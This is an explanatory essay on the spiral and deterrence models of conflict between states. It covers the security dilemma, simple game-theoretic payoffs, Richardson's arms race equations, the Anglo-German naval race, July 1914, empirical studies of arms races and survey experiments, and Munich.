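# Spiral and deterrence models of conflict, and when to reassure a rival

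## Two opposite explanations of how wars start

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two explanations in international relations of how states that might have stayed at peace end up at war. Both start from a choice that any government with a dangerous rival faces. It can threaten the rival by building up its forces, gathering allies and warning of punishment, or it can conciliate the rival with concessions, rewards or restraint in its own arming. Either policy can make matters worse. A threat may frighten the rival into arming faster, and a concession may convince it that a little more pressure will bring another.

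Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares threats and inducements in a handout for students, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2017). The choice between them hardly matters when both would work or neither would. But Van Evera thinks that often one would improve the rival's conduct and the other would worsen it, so a government that chooses wrongly helps produce the hostility it wanted to prevent. The spiral model describes what happens when a government wrongly chooses threats, and the deterrence model describes what happens when it wrongly chooses concessions.

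### The security dilemma

The spiral model grew out of the security dilemma, the older idea that steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. The political scientist John Herz, who coined the term, argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that groups with no authority above them have to worry about attack. To be safe from each other's power, they acquire more of their own, which makes their neighbours less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. No group ever feels safe enough to stop, even if none of them wants conquest.

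Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, arrived at much the same idea at the same time by thinking about how judgements of a war change with distance. Butterfield (1950), in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, observed that people in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that each side was half right and that a predicament had set them against each other. Butterfield called the underlying condition "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and saw no prospect that leaders could escape it. Wheeler (2008), in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, points out that Herz, by contrast, thought two adversaries could come to recognise each other's hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own. If Butterfield was right, a policy of reassurance has little chance of working.

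Other readers objected that Butterfield was too kind. In 1951 a reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* complained that his essays carried Christian charity almost to excess, and argued that the power of bad men is never negligible. Two years later *Life* magazine attacked him for insisting that guilt was universal and for recommending that the West treat the Soviet Union like any other great power. Ian Hall recounts the *Life* episode in a study of Butterfield's work on international relations. The complaint is serious because two governments are victims of a predicament only if both would have been content with peace.

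The American political scientist Robert Jervis did the most to turn the idea into a tool of analysis. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) noted that a private citizen can put bars on the windows or move to a safer neighbourhood without alarming anyone but criminals. States seldom have such options. The British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald may well have been sincere when he assured the Japanese between the world wars that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. But a fleet large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open was also large enough to raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. Britain and Germany had faced the same problem in their naval race before 1914.

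Jervis added two reasons why even satisfied states have trouble staying at peace. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that is content today may not be content in ten years. A state may also believe that its safety requires control of things beyond its borders, such as a buffer zone or supplies that might stop in wartime. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so the General Staff found a new region to guard on the approaches to India, each further from India than the last. A state can therefore expand a long way without valuing expansion for its own sake, and its neighbours may find this hard to believe.

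Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, split the dilemma into two decisions. A state must first interpret whether a rival is arming to protect itself or to gain something. The rival's weapons rarely settle the question, because even a defensive system can help a state attack if it also has offensive weapons. Russian and Chinese planners have distrusted American missile defences for this reason. The state must then decide whether to respond with signals meant to deter or signals meant to reassure. Misplaced suspicion can create hostility that neither side intended, while misplaced trust can leave the state open to coercion. The British government faced both risks in the mid-1930s, when it was unsure what the new Nazi regime wanted. Confronting German rearmament might inflame German nationalism, but accepting it might give Germany a head start in an arms race.

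### Jervis's comparison

By the 1970s, American security policy had rested on deterrence for a generation. American leaders first relied on nuclear weapons to discourage Soviet or Chinese attacks on allies in Europe and the Far East. Once the Soviet Union and China could launch nuclear attacks across continents, American leaders also relied on these weapons to protect the United States itself. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis explains that one actor deters another by convincing it that the expected punishment for some action outweighs the expected value of taking it. The expected punishment depends on how much the target thinks it would suffer and how likely it thinks the threatener is to act. Strategists therefore worried about credibility and what an adversary would conclude from any retreat. Critics of the policy, including the psychologist Charles Osgood, worried that Soviet leaders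 might be afraid and would take each new American weapon as a reason to build their own.

Jervis first compared these two bodies of thought, and asked what separated them, in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He called them "deterrence" and "the spiral model." Van Evera later added "model" to "deterrence" because he thought the concepts Jervis had grouped under that term amount to a model.

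Van Evera's handout is useful because it identifies which side holds each false belief. In the spiral model, the only misperception is the punishing state's belief that punishment will improve the other side's behaviour. The other side, angered or frightened, instead widens its aims or becomes readier to fight for those it has. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. Two states with only minor differences can reach the brink of war this way, so the model's remedy is conciliation.

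In the deterrence model, each side misperceives the other. One state makes concessions, expecting them to improve its rival's behaviour. The rival believes that its threats extracted the concessions, so it makes new demands backed by new threats. The result is a series of retreats, and war comes only after the conceding state decides to stand firm and says so. Its rival, having watched it give way before, wrongly disbelieves the warning and goes too far. Under this model, the remedy is to stand firm from the start.

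The two accounts overlap at one point. A government that thinks its neighbour is cowardly may bully it and set off a spiral, as Van Evera notes in another MIT OpenCourseWare handout, and earlier appeasement may have given it that opinion. Van Evera expects this spiral to develop more slowly, or not at all, because the bully knows it is doing harm and the victim's resistance soon disproves the assumption of cowardice. He also reserves the name "spiral model" for conflicts that feed on misperception, and treats spirals that come from security competition alone separately. In the second kind, two governments may understand each other quite well and still arm, because neither can be sure of the other's next government.

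The First World War became the standard example of the spiral model because many later observers thought the great powers had frightened one another into a war over differences they could have settled. The 1930s became the standard example of the deterrence model because Britain and France made concessions to Hitler, most famously at Munich in 1938, and in the summer of 1939 he doubted that Britain would fight. Neither case fits its model closely. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) judged that the Second World War would have come even if each side had read the other correctly, since both preferred fighting to making the concessions needed for peace. In 1914, governments may have been broadly right about one another's intentions.

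Jervis also warned that a series of mutually hostile steps does not prove that the spiral model applies, because the steps may only bring an existing conflict into the open. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and misperceptions were common. But Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its domination of China, and the United States preferred fighting to accepting that domination. Historians have similarly disagreed about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that nobody wanted it and that the French and British governments escalated a trivial quarrel by trying to resolve it. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the beginning.

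Higonnet and Blainey disagree about what the two governments wanted. Jervis thought that supporters of the spiral model and supporters of deterrence likewise disagree mostly about the intentions of a particular state, and much less about how states in general behave. Someone who thinks the rival is frightened will recommend conciliation, someone who thinks it is ambitious will recommend firmness, and either might change sides if persuaded that they had misread the rival.

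### Two types of state and three games

To state that disagreement exactly, we need to define what a state wants. Suppose that each of two states can either cooperate, which means holding back, or defect, which means arming or pressing its advantage, so that there are four possible outcomes. A security-seeking state likes mutual restraint best, then exploiting the other's restraint, then mutual defection, and it likes being exploited least. A greedy state differs only in that it prefers exploiting the other's restraint to mutual restraint. Much current policy advice depends on this distinction. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, calls a security-seeking state "insecure" and writes that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, whereas an insecure one raises the security dilemma and has no such simple answer.

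A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, ranked the outcomes of building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan in this way. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If both Britain and Russia built, they would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build, the only outcome whose ranking distinguishes a security-seeking state from a greedy one.

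In the examples below, a security-seeking state gets a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for exploiting the other state, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. A greedy state gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 2 for exploiting the other, and its other payoffs are the same. In each table, the first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

Two security-seeking states are playing a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but lose it if one of them runs after a rabbit.

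| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each state does best by copying the other. If B will cooperate, A gets 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If B will defect, A gets −1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it defects. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) to A on average and defecting is worth *p*, so A should cooperate when *p* is above one half. If being exploited is worth −3 instead of −1, the threshold rises to three quarters. A then needs more confidence in B before it will cooperate, even though it wants peace as much as before.

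Jervis considered this fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and illustrated it with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island, could safely wait until an aggressor's intentions were plain. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would already have been in grave danger by then. So Austria claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, and British leaders rejected the claim.

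Two greedy states are playing a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Confidence that the other side will cooperate does not help here, because A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (2 rather than 1) or defects (0 rather than −1). The same is true for B, so if they play only once, both defect and get 0, although both would have preferred 1 each from cooperating. If the game is repeated indefinitely, even greedy states can have a reason to cooperate.

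In the third case A is security-seeking and B is greedy.

| Mixed case | B (greedy) cooperates | B (greedy) defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A (security-seeking) cooperates** | 2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A (security-seeking) defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

B defects whatever A does. If A knows this, it also defects, and both get 0. Two frightened security-seekers who don't trust each other also get 0. An observer who sees two states arming against each other therefore cannot tell from that alone whether one, both or neither is greedy. The two governments may not be able to tell either, and whether a state can ever read its rival's motives is a hard question.

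In terms of the tables, a spiral occurs when two states are in the stag hunt and at least one believes it is in the mixed case. That state defects to be safe, the other defects in response, and neither gets the 2 it could have had. Deterrence fails when A is in the mixed case but believes it is in the stag hunt. A cooperates and gets −1, while its rival gets 2 and a reason to try again. Firmness can work in the mixed case because even the greedy state prefers mutual restraint, at 1, to mutual defection, at 0. If A can convince B that it will match whatever B does, B can choose only between those two outcomes and will hold back. Some states are worse than the greedy type in these tables. No such threat would have held back Hitler as Jervis describes him, because he would rather have fought than accept the terms on which peace was possible.

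### Reassurance, appeasement and disarmament

"Conciliation" covers several different policies, though Van Evera's handout uses "appeasement" for nearly all of them. Reassurance means trying to convince a rival that one does not intend to harm it. Appeasement means meeting a rival's demands to remove its reason for conflict. Disarmament means reducing one's own weapons, whatever the motive.

Reassurance addresses a rival's fear, while appeasement addresses its demands, and a rival may have either without the other. If two neighbours dispute a border province and one hands it over, that is appeasement. If it keeps the province but invites the other's officers to watch its military exercises, so that they can see it is not preparing an invasion, that is reassurance. If it disbands a division to save money, it has disarmed, but it may have reassured nobody, since the other side may not notice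 or may suspect a trick. These policies can overlap, as when a state cuts its forces near the border to reassure its rival.

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis suggests that Britain might have successfully appeased Germany before 1914 if it had seen Germany differently. He uses "appeased" in what he calls the older sense, without the negative meaning it later acquired. He adds that Britain could not have safely let Germany win another European war, whatever Germany's goals were.

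A government can reassure a rival without being weak. Jervis argued that because a government can seldom be certain which type of rival it faces, it should look for policies that will not fail disastrously if its guess is wrong. Such policies combine threats and a visible willingness to fight with promises and a believable readiness to consider the other side's interests. He conceded that this was difficult, and that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully dealt with the problem.

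## The case that arming provokes a frightened rival

Supporters of the spiral model argue that a government may keep arming even though this makes it less safe, because it misreads its rival's response. In their account, a government worried about its neighbour adds some warships, wanting them only for defence. The neighbour cannot see that intention, so it plans for what the ships could do and builds some of its own. The first government knows that it meant no harm and assumes that the neighbour knows this too, so fear does not seem to explain the response. It takes the neighbour's new ships as evidence that the neighbour was hostile all along, and arms again.

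A spiral can begin when only one of the two governments is afraid. In the stag hunt from the previous section, a security-seeking state cooperates only if it thinks the other probably will. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is greedy, A will arm. B may be certain that A wants only safety, but if B knows how suspicious A is, it expects A to arm and so arms too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) show more generally, in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, that once either side's mistrust is high enough, both always take the hostile action, even if both would have preferred peace.

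### Why governments miss their own part

A government that understood why its neighbour was arming might stop its own buildup, or at least explain it. In an MIT OpenCourseWare handout comparing the two models, Van Evera offers three explanations of why governments so often fail to understand their neighbours' reasons.

One cause of the spiral is psychological. Leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is and believe that circumstances, usually the rival's behaviour, forced it on them. They also assume that the rival sees this as clearly as they do. When the rival objects or arms, they conclude that it knows it is in the wrong and is only testing whether they will call its bluff. Firmness then looks like the obvious policy, because they expect a bluffer to back down.

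In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on how Americans and East Asians judge their rivals, Abbe (2026) retells an example that Jervis took from the Vietnam War. During a truce in 1967, American policymakers treated the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as evidence of continued aggressive intentions. They did not acknowledge that Hanoi could draw the same conclusion about the United States, which was sending in more troops and supplies at the time. They may well have been right about what Hanoi wanted, but they were wrong to treat as proof something that their own side was also doing. Abbe cautions that the tendency behind such errors, to keep one's beliefs consistent, has some distinctively Western features, so Chinese leaders may not make quite the same ones.

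*The Damocles Delusion* reports that a sense of their state's power makes people see more threats. In American experiments, people perceived more threat when power was rising than when it was declining. In Cold War documents from the US government's published diplomatic record, a greater sense of American power went with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If this is right, an arms build-up can leave a government feeling less secure even before its rival reacts.

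Van Evera's second explanation is nationalism. Schoolbooks and public speeches give a flattering account of the nation's past, largely to build patriotism and a willingness to sacrifice. Citizens who learn this version do not know that their country injured others, so they cannot see why another society might have a grievance or fear being injured again, and its complaints sound to them like malice.

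The last explanation is that governments misjudge how states respond to threats. A threatened state can "balance" by resisting and finding allies, or "bandwagon" by giving way to the stronger side. Van Evera thinks states mostly balance. A government that believes they bandwagon will threaten its rivals, expecting them to concede, and will be surprised when they resist.

### Three types of spiral

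These errors do not all require the same remedy, and some spirals involve no error. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral and that this has hurt research. He sorts spirals by what the escalating government knows.

In a tragic spiral, a state understands that its measures threaten the other state and expects a hostile response, but goes ahead because it can find no other way to be safe. Van Evera offers no remedy for this kind of spiral. Better information would not help, since nobody is mistaken, so any remedy has to change the circumstances. Jervis thought the danger was lower where states could defend themselves more easily than they could attack, because a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

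In another kind of spiral, a government threatens its rival on purpose because it believes that threats produce compliance. Each failed punishment then leads to a harsher one, as in the previous section. Van Evera's examples of people who held this belief are Kaiser Wilhelm II, the Prussian general Friedrich von Bernhardi, the American air force general Curtis LeMay and Japan's wartime prime minister Tojo. The remedy is to learn that states tend to balance against a threat rather than comply with it.

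The remaining kind begins by accident, when a government harms an interest it did not know its rival had and then mistakes the rival's anger for unprovoked hostility. In 1950, during the Korean War, American leaders sent their forces towards the Yalu river on the Chinese border. Because they did not think of themselves as a threat to China, they did not realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping those forces away. China then entered the war. Van Evera sees Russia's conduct before the Crimean War, in 1853–54, as another example. He recommends that governments study their rivals' interests and perceptions, and stop making their own past conduct look better than it was.

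A government using this typology has to work out which kind of spiral it is in, and one country can provide examples of more than one kind. Germany's Wilhelm II believed in threats, but Van Evera says he also failed to understand Britain's interest in preventing any single state from dominating Europe.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical version of the spiral comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also made major contributions to the mathematics of weather. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets them out as follows, where *x* and *y* are the arms of countries A and B:

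dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms are growing. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure "fatigue", or how much the cost of existing arms holds back further growth. The constants *g* and *h* measure "grievances", or anything that makes a country arm regardless of what the other has.

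The race settles down if *ab* is greater than *kl*. If B adds one unit of arms, the level at which A's equation balances rises by *k/a*. Each unit A adds then raises B's level by *l/b*, so after one full round the original unit has produced *kl/ab* further units. If that number is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the race dies out, while above one the rounds keep growing.

Suppose *a* = *b* = 1, *g* = *h* = 10, and both countries start with no arms. If *k* = *l* = 0.5, then *kl* is 0.25, which is less than *ab* = 1. Growth stops when *x* = 0.5*y* + 10 and *y* = 0.5*x* + 10, which gives 20 each. If *k* = *l* = 1.2, then *kl* is 1.44, which is greater than *ab*, and the countries never stop arming.

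| Time | Arms of each country, *k* = *l* = 0.5 | Arms of each country, *k* = *l* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 86 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 319 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 2,680 |

Even the stable race is wasteful. If neither country reacted to the other, each would stop at 10. By reacting, they double their arms and still end up level with each other.

The unstable race can also run downwards. Suppose *k* and *l* stay at 1.2, but an equal amount of goodwill replaces the grievances, so that *g* = *h* = −10. Two countries that each start with more than 50 units still race upwards without limit, while two that each start with less than 50 disarm completely. This result should encourage anyone who favours reassurance, because a modest change in attitudes or starting forces can reverse the race. It also suggests that a small gesture may do nothing when both sides are heavily armed.

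Adding countries makes stability harder to achieve. Smith notes that every pair among three countries may be stable while the three together are not. For example, if fatigue is 1 and every reaction coefficient is 0.6, any two countries would settle, because the product of their reaction coefficients, 0.36, is less than the product of their fatigue coefficients, 1. But if three equally armed countries each react to two rivals, each country's combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, and the race escalates without limit. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a lag in reactions to a more elaborate version of the model. It finds that, past certain critical delays, a steady level of arms can give way to repeating cycles in which the countries build up, tire, relax and then become frightened again.

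Richardson did not think governments had to behave like this. He called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations also don't include a decision to go to war. Richardson took runaway growth to mean war, but a critic, Professor Piaggio, pointed out that it might just as naturally mean bankruptcy. Diehl (2020) reviews Richardson's replies in *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War*. Richardson said that no state was known to have gone bankrupt in an arms race, which Diehl thinks is still true. He also said that the strain became so great that people felt the outbreak of war as a relief, which Diehl finds unconvincing. Diehl prefers Richardson's suggestion that *x* should represent threats minus cooperation. Two rivals that trade heavily might then arm a good deal without runaway growth. Diehl complains that later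 researchers mostly forgot this.

### The Anglo-German naval race and July 1914

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War. He added up the military spending of the two opposing alliances from 1908 to 1914, found that it grew exponentially, and took this as support. The support is weak because, as Smith points out, spending would also grow exponentially if each country had a military industry pushing for more, or if both were responding to some third country. The history of particular decisions is more informative, and the usual example is the naval race between Britain and Germany.

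Germany began its naval programme with a law in 1898 and doubled the planned fleet with another in 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted a fleet large enough that Britain would not risk fighting it, even if it could not defeat the Royal Navy. He expected British governments to become more accommodating as the fleet grew. Instead, Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. In 1906 it launched HMS Dreadnought, which made existing battleships obsolete. Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year in 1908, and Britain responded in 1909 with a programme of eight. Tirpitz held the belief in bandwagoning that Van Evera describes, and it failed as Van Evera would predict.

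Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked the danger that their own fleet posed to German colonies and trade. After the war, Grey wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war and that arms on one side require arms on the other. This describes the spiral, although as a minister he had seen a threat from only one side. He was hardly neutral, since blaming armaments in general spread the responsibility for a war that Britain had entered while he was in office.

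The naval race fits the spiral model only in part. Each side plainly reacted to the other, and neither gained the safety it wanted. But Germany built its fleet partly to extract concessions, so British alarm was at least partly justified. The race also did not escalate indefinitely. By 1912 Germany was shifting money to the army, and Britain had kept its lead at sea. Talks in Berlin that year failed largely because the German government wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war, and the British cabinet refused. By then the obstacle to agreement was a dispute over who should dominate Europe.

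The spiral is easier to see in the land mobilisations of July 1914. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia mobilised its army in support of Serbia, which its leaders could regard as a precaution against being caught unready. German war plans depended on defeating France before Russia was ready to fight, so German leaders thought they could not wait. Every government could describe its own mobilisation as defensive and its enemy's as a step towards attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the historian Christopher Clark for the view that Europe's leaders "sleepwalked" into a war that none of them truly wanted.

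Other historians, following Fritz Fischer, put much more weight on German ambition. Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, and Germany had promised its support early in July, knowing that Russia might fight. Fear and haste help explain how a Balkan war became a European one within a week, but they do much less to explain why Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, warns that misperceptions are hard to identify and that their effect on the outbreak of a war is hard to judge. To show that a leader misread a rival, a historian has to know what the rival intended, and historians still disagree about what German leaders intended in 1914.

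### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have compared many disputes to test whether arming is generally dangerous, since a single war cannot settle the question. In *Arms Races and Escalation: Some New Evidence* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. The result drew wide attention because it appeared during a campaign for nuclear disarmament.

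Wallace's finding did not hold up well. He had divided each world war into many pairs of opponents, so a single war could count as confirmation several times. In 1983, Diehl counted the cases again using different rules. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that ten of the thirteen wars in his data followed no such build-up. In a later chapter, Diehl calls the original study severely flawed and impossible to replicate.

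Susan Sample reopened the question in 1997 and found that disputes were more likely to escalate to war when both sides had been arming. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* that researchers still needed to establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, states arm because they already expect to fight.

These studies had another weakness. They began with disputes, so they left out deterrence's successes, in which a build-up frightened a rival so thoroughly that no dispute arose. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison, avoided this problem. It covered pairs of states that were already strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, and identified arms races whether or not a dispute followed. Arms races made both military disputes and wars more likely.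 This is better evidence for the spiral view than Wallace's count because it includes peaceful arms races, but it cannot rule out that rivals race when their quarrel is getting worse for some other reason.

Diehl describes a consensus that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but continuing disagreement over whether they cause wars or are merely a symptom of whatever does. He also thinks researchers have neglected Richardson's useful suggestion that the dangerous races are those in which the growth in arms is accelerating. Most researchers instead measure how fast arms are growing each year.

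### Survey experiments in China and the United States

The spiral model also requires a psychological bias, in which each side thinks of its own actions as defensive and fails to realise how the other side sees them. Researchers can test this part of the model more directly. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They found evidence of the bias in both countries, and it was especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents.

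They also tested whether asking people to see themselves through the rival's eyes would make them more conciliatory. It did change the policies that respondents preferred, but often towards escalation. According to a fuller summary on Quek's faculty page at the University of Hong Kong, perspective-taking can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals. Someone who imagines the rival's point of view may discover that the rival is frightened, but may also discover that it wants something she is unwilling to give up. This complicates Van Evera's advice that governments should study how their rivals see them. The advice may still be sound for a government that has misunderstood its rival, but better understanding need not produce a softer policy.

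Other results are more favourable to empathy. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* finds that seeing issues through other states' eyes raises public support for international agreements, although attachment to a political party weakens the effect. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyses survey data from China and the United States, concludes that perspective-taking reduces the preference for escalation. It also finds that nationalism is consistently associated with hawkish views, as Van Evera's nationalist explanation would suggest. The effect of perspective-taking probably depends on who is asked, whose perspective they are asked to take, and what is at stake.

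This suspicion seems hard to dispel. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four conditions that scholars expect to ease the security dilemma: defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, the two economies depend on each other, both countries have nuclear weapons, and the other side faces the same dilemma. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

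Two other studies by Kertzer give some reason to doubt that the officials and advisers who make foreign policy do better than ordinary respondents. A 2022 analysis of 162 paired experimental treatments, each tried on both political elites and the general public, found that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and the public decide. In three large experiments published the same year, he and his colleagues found that people deciding in groups were just as prone to several biases that favour hawkish choices as people deciding alone.

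### Domestic causes and real conflicts of interest

Many critics doubt that states arm in response to each other at all. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas called the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false", based on research into how particular weapons came about. In his view, the demands of each country's own armaments policy drive its programmes. Statistical work partly supports him. Smith reports that most surveys of the literature find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

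This objection weakens Richardson's account of why countries arm more than it weakens the advice people draw from the spiral model. A build-up that begins with a shipbuilder's lobbying can still frighten the neighbours. In the stable example above, if domestic pressure in A raises *g* from 10 to 20 while nothing changes inside B, A's arms rise from 20 to about 33 and B's from 20 to about 27. B's arms have grown by about a third because of politics in A. A's leaders know that the ships were meant to please voters in a port city, so they are especially likely to find B's reaction unreasonable. If B would not have reacted to the build-up, however, A's restraint will not change B's policy.

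A different objection is that, although states react to each other, the typical conflict is not between two frightened ones. Andrew Kydd, who gave the spiral model its mathematical form, argued that tragic spirals between security-seeking states are probably a small proportion of the conflicts we observe, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when the two sides meet repeatedly and neither can tell what the other has seen. Suppose A holds back, but B mistakenly thinks it has seen a hostile move and retaliates. A does not know about B's mistake, so the retaliation looks like aggression, and A responds in kind. In their model, one such error can start a long conflict, and the chance of a tragic conflict remains substantial even as errors become extremely rare.

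Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, when she was Speaker of the US House of Representatives, has been cited as an example of two sides interpreting the same event differently. Most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the existing arrangement over the island, but China saw it as a significant escalation and, as Abbe recounts, stepped up its military manoeuvres. American leaders later remarked that each side tended to read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint.

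In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis himself argued that the Cold War was not a pure security dilemma, which requires two states that would both have been content with the existing order. Fear made the Cold War worse, and each side misread defensive moves by the other. But the two governments also stood for rival social systems, and each wanted changes in the world that the other could not accept. For example, a Soviet leader convinced that the United States would never attack would still have had to decide whether to allow free elections in Poland.

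## The case that concessions invite further demands

Supporters of the deterrence model worry about greedy rivals. A greedy state doesn't know how much its opponent will risk over an issue, and one way to find out is to demand something. If the opponent gives way, it seems to care little about such issues or to be very afraid of war, so the greedy state demands more next time. President Harry Truman used this argument to justify American intervention in Korea in 1950. In a report to the nation, quoted in *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015), he said that a failure to respond "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression ...".

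Political scientists use "resolve" for a state's willingness to risk war to get what it wants, and "reputation for resolve" for what other states believe about that willingness. The economist Thomas Schelling argued during the Cold War that if the United States failed to answer a Soviet probe in one place, it would face bolder probes in others. In the strong version of this view, backing down on one commitment weakens the credibility of all the others, so a retreat in a territorial dispute in Asia could change what a different rival expected in a dispute over a government in Europe.

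### How one concession can lead to a war

Suppose a challenger gains 1 if it takes something unopposed and loses 3 if the defender fights. If it puts the chance of resistance at *q*, the expected value of a challenge is (1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 1 − 4*q*. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the challenger acts when *q* is below 25 per cent. At 40 per cent, a challenge is worth −0.6 and the challenger does nothing. Now suppose the defender concedes a smaller matter, which lowers the challenger's estimate to 20 per cent. A challenge is then worth 0.2, so the challenger goes ahead. If the defender fights, the concession has led to a war.

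How far a concession should lower the challenger's estimate that the defender is resolute depends on which defenders would have made it. Suppose the challenger believes that 40 in every 100 defenders would fight over the larger issue and the other 60 would give way on anything. If 15 of the 40 resolute defenders would also have conceded the smaller issue, then 15 of the 75 who concede are resolute, and the estimate falls to 20 per cent. If more than 20 of them would have conceded it, the estimate stays above 25 per cent, which in this example is high enough to deter a challenge. On this reasoning, a concession is dangerous when few resolute defenders would have made it.

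This helps explain two pieces of advice in Van Evera's MIT OpenCourseWare handout. Conceding to an illegitimate claim suggests wider weakness than conceding to a legitimate one, which a resolute state might well have granted. Appeasing a strong state is also riskier than appeasing a weak one, because a strong state is more likely to think that its threats won the concession.

The defender's later warning fails for a similar reason. A government that is bluffing will give the same warning as one that means to fight, so the words alone leave the challenger's estimate at 20 per cent. Jervis thought that a reputation for low resolve would be especially hard to reverse, because people are slow to change their image of others. Statements and symbolic gestures would not be enough, and the state would have to run an obviously high risk or fight a damaging conflict. He called this plausible but admitted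 that it lacked evidence.

A concession can also do harm without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose the defender hands over a fortified mountain range. The challenger still puts the chance of resistance at 40 per cent, but its loss from a war would now be 1 instead of 3. A challenge is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, so the challenger goes ahead. Van Evera calls such resources cumulative, and warns that a state which acquires them may enlarge its aims because it can now take what it could not take before. This can happen without either side misreading the other. The harm is also harder to repair. A government that has given a false impression of weakness can try to correct it, at some loss to itself, by standing firm over something else, but doing so won't get the mountains back.

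### Munich

By September 1938 Hitler had rearmed Germany, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland and annexed Austria, and neither Britain nor France had fought. At Munich the two governments agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. In March 1939 Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Britain then promised to defend Poland. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

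The sequence follows the deterrence model closely, and Hitler's own words seem to support it. According to notes of a speech to his commanders in August 1939, he called his enemies "little worms" and said he had seen them at Munich. But in the same speech he described British and French military weaknesses at some length, and these might have been enough to persuade him without Munich.

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, examines German leaders' decisions during the crises of the 1930s and argues that they judged British and French threats by the military balance, not by whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. They believed the threats while the balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany.

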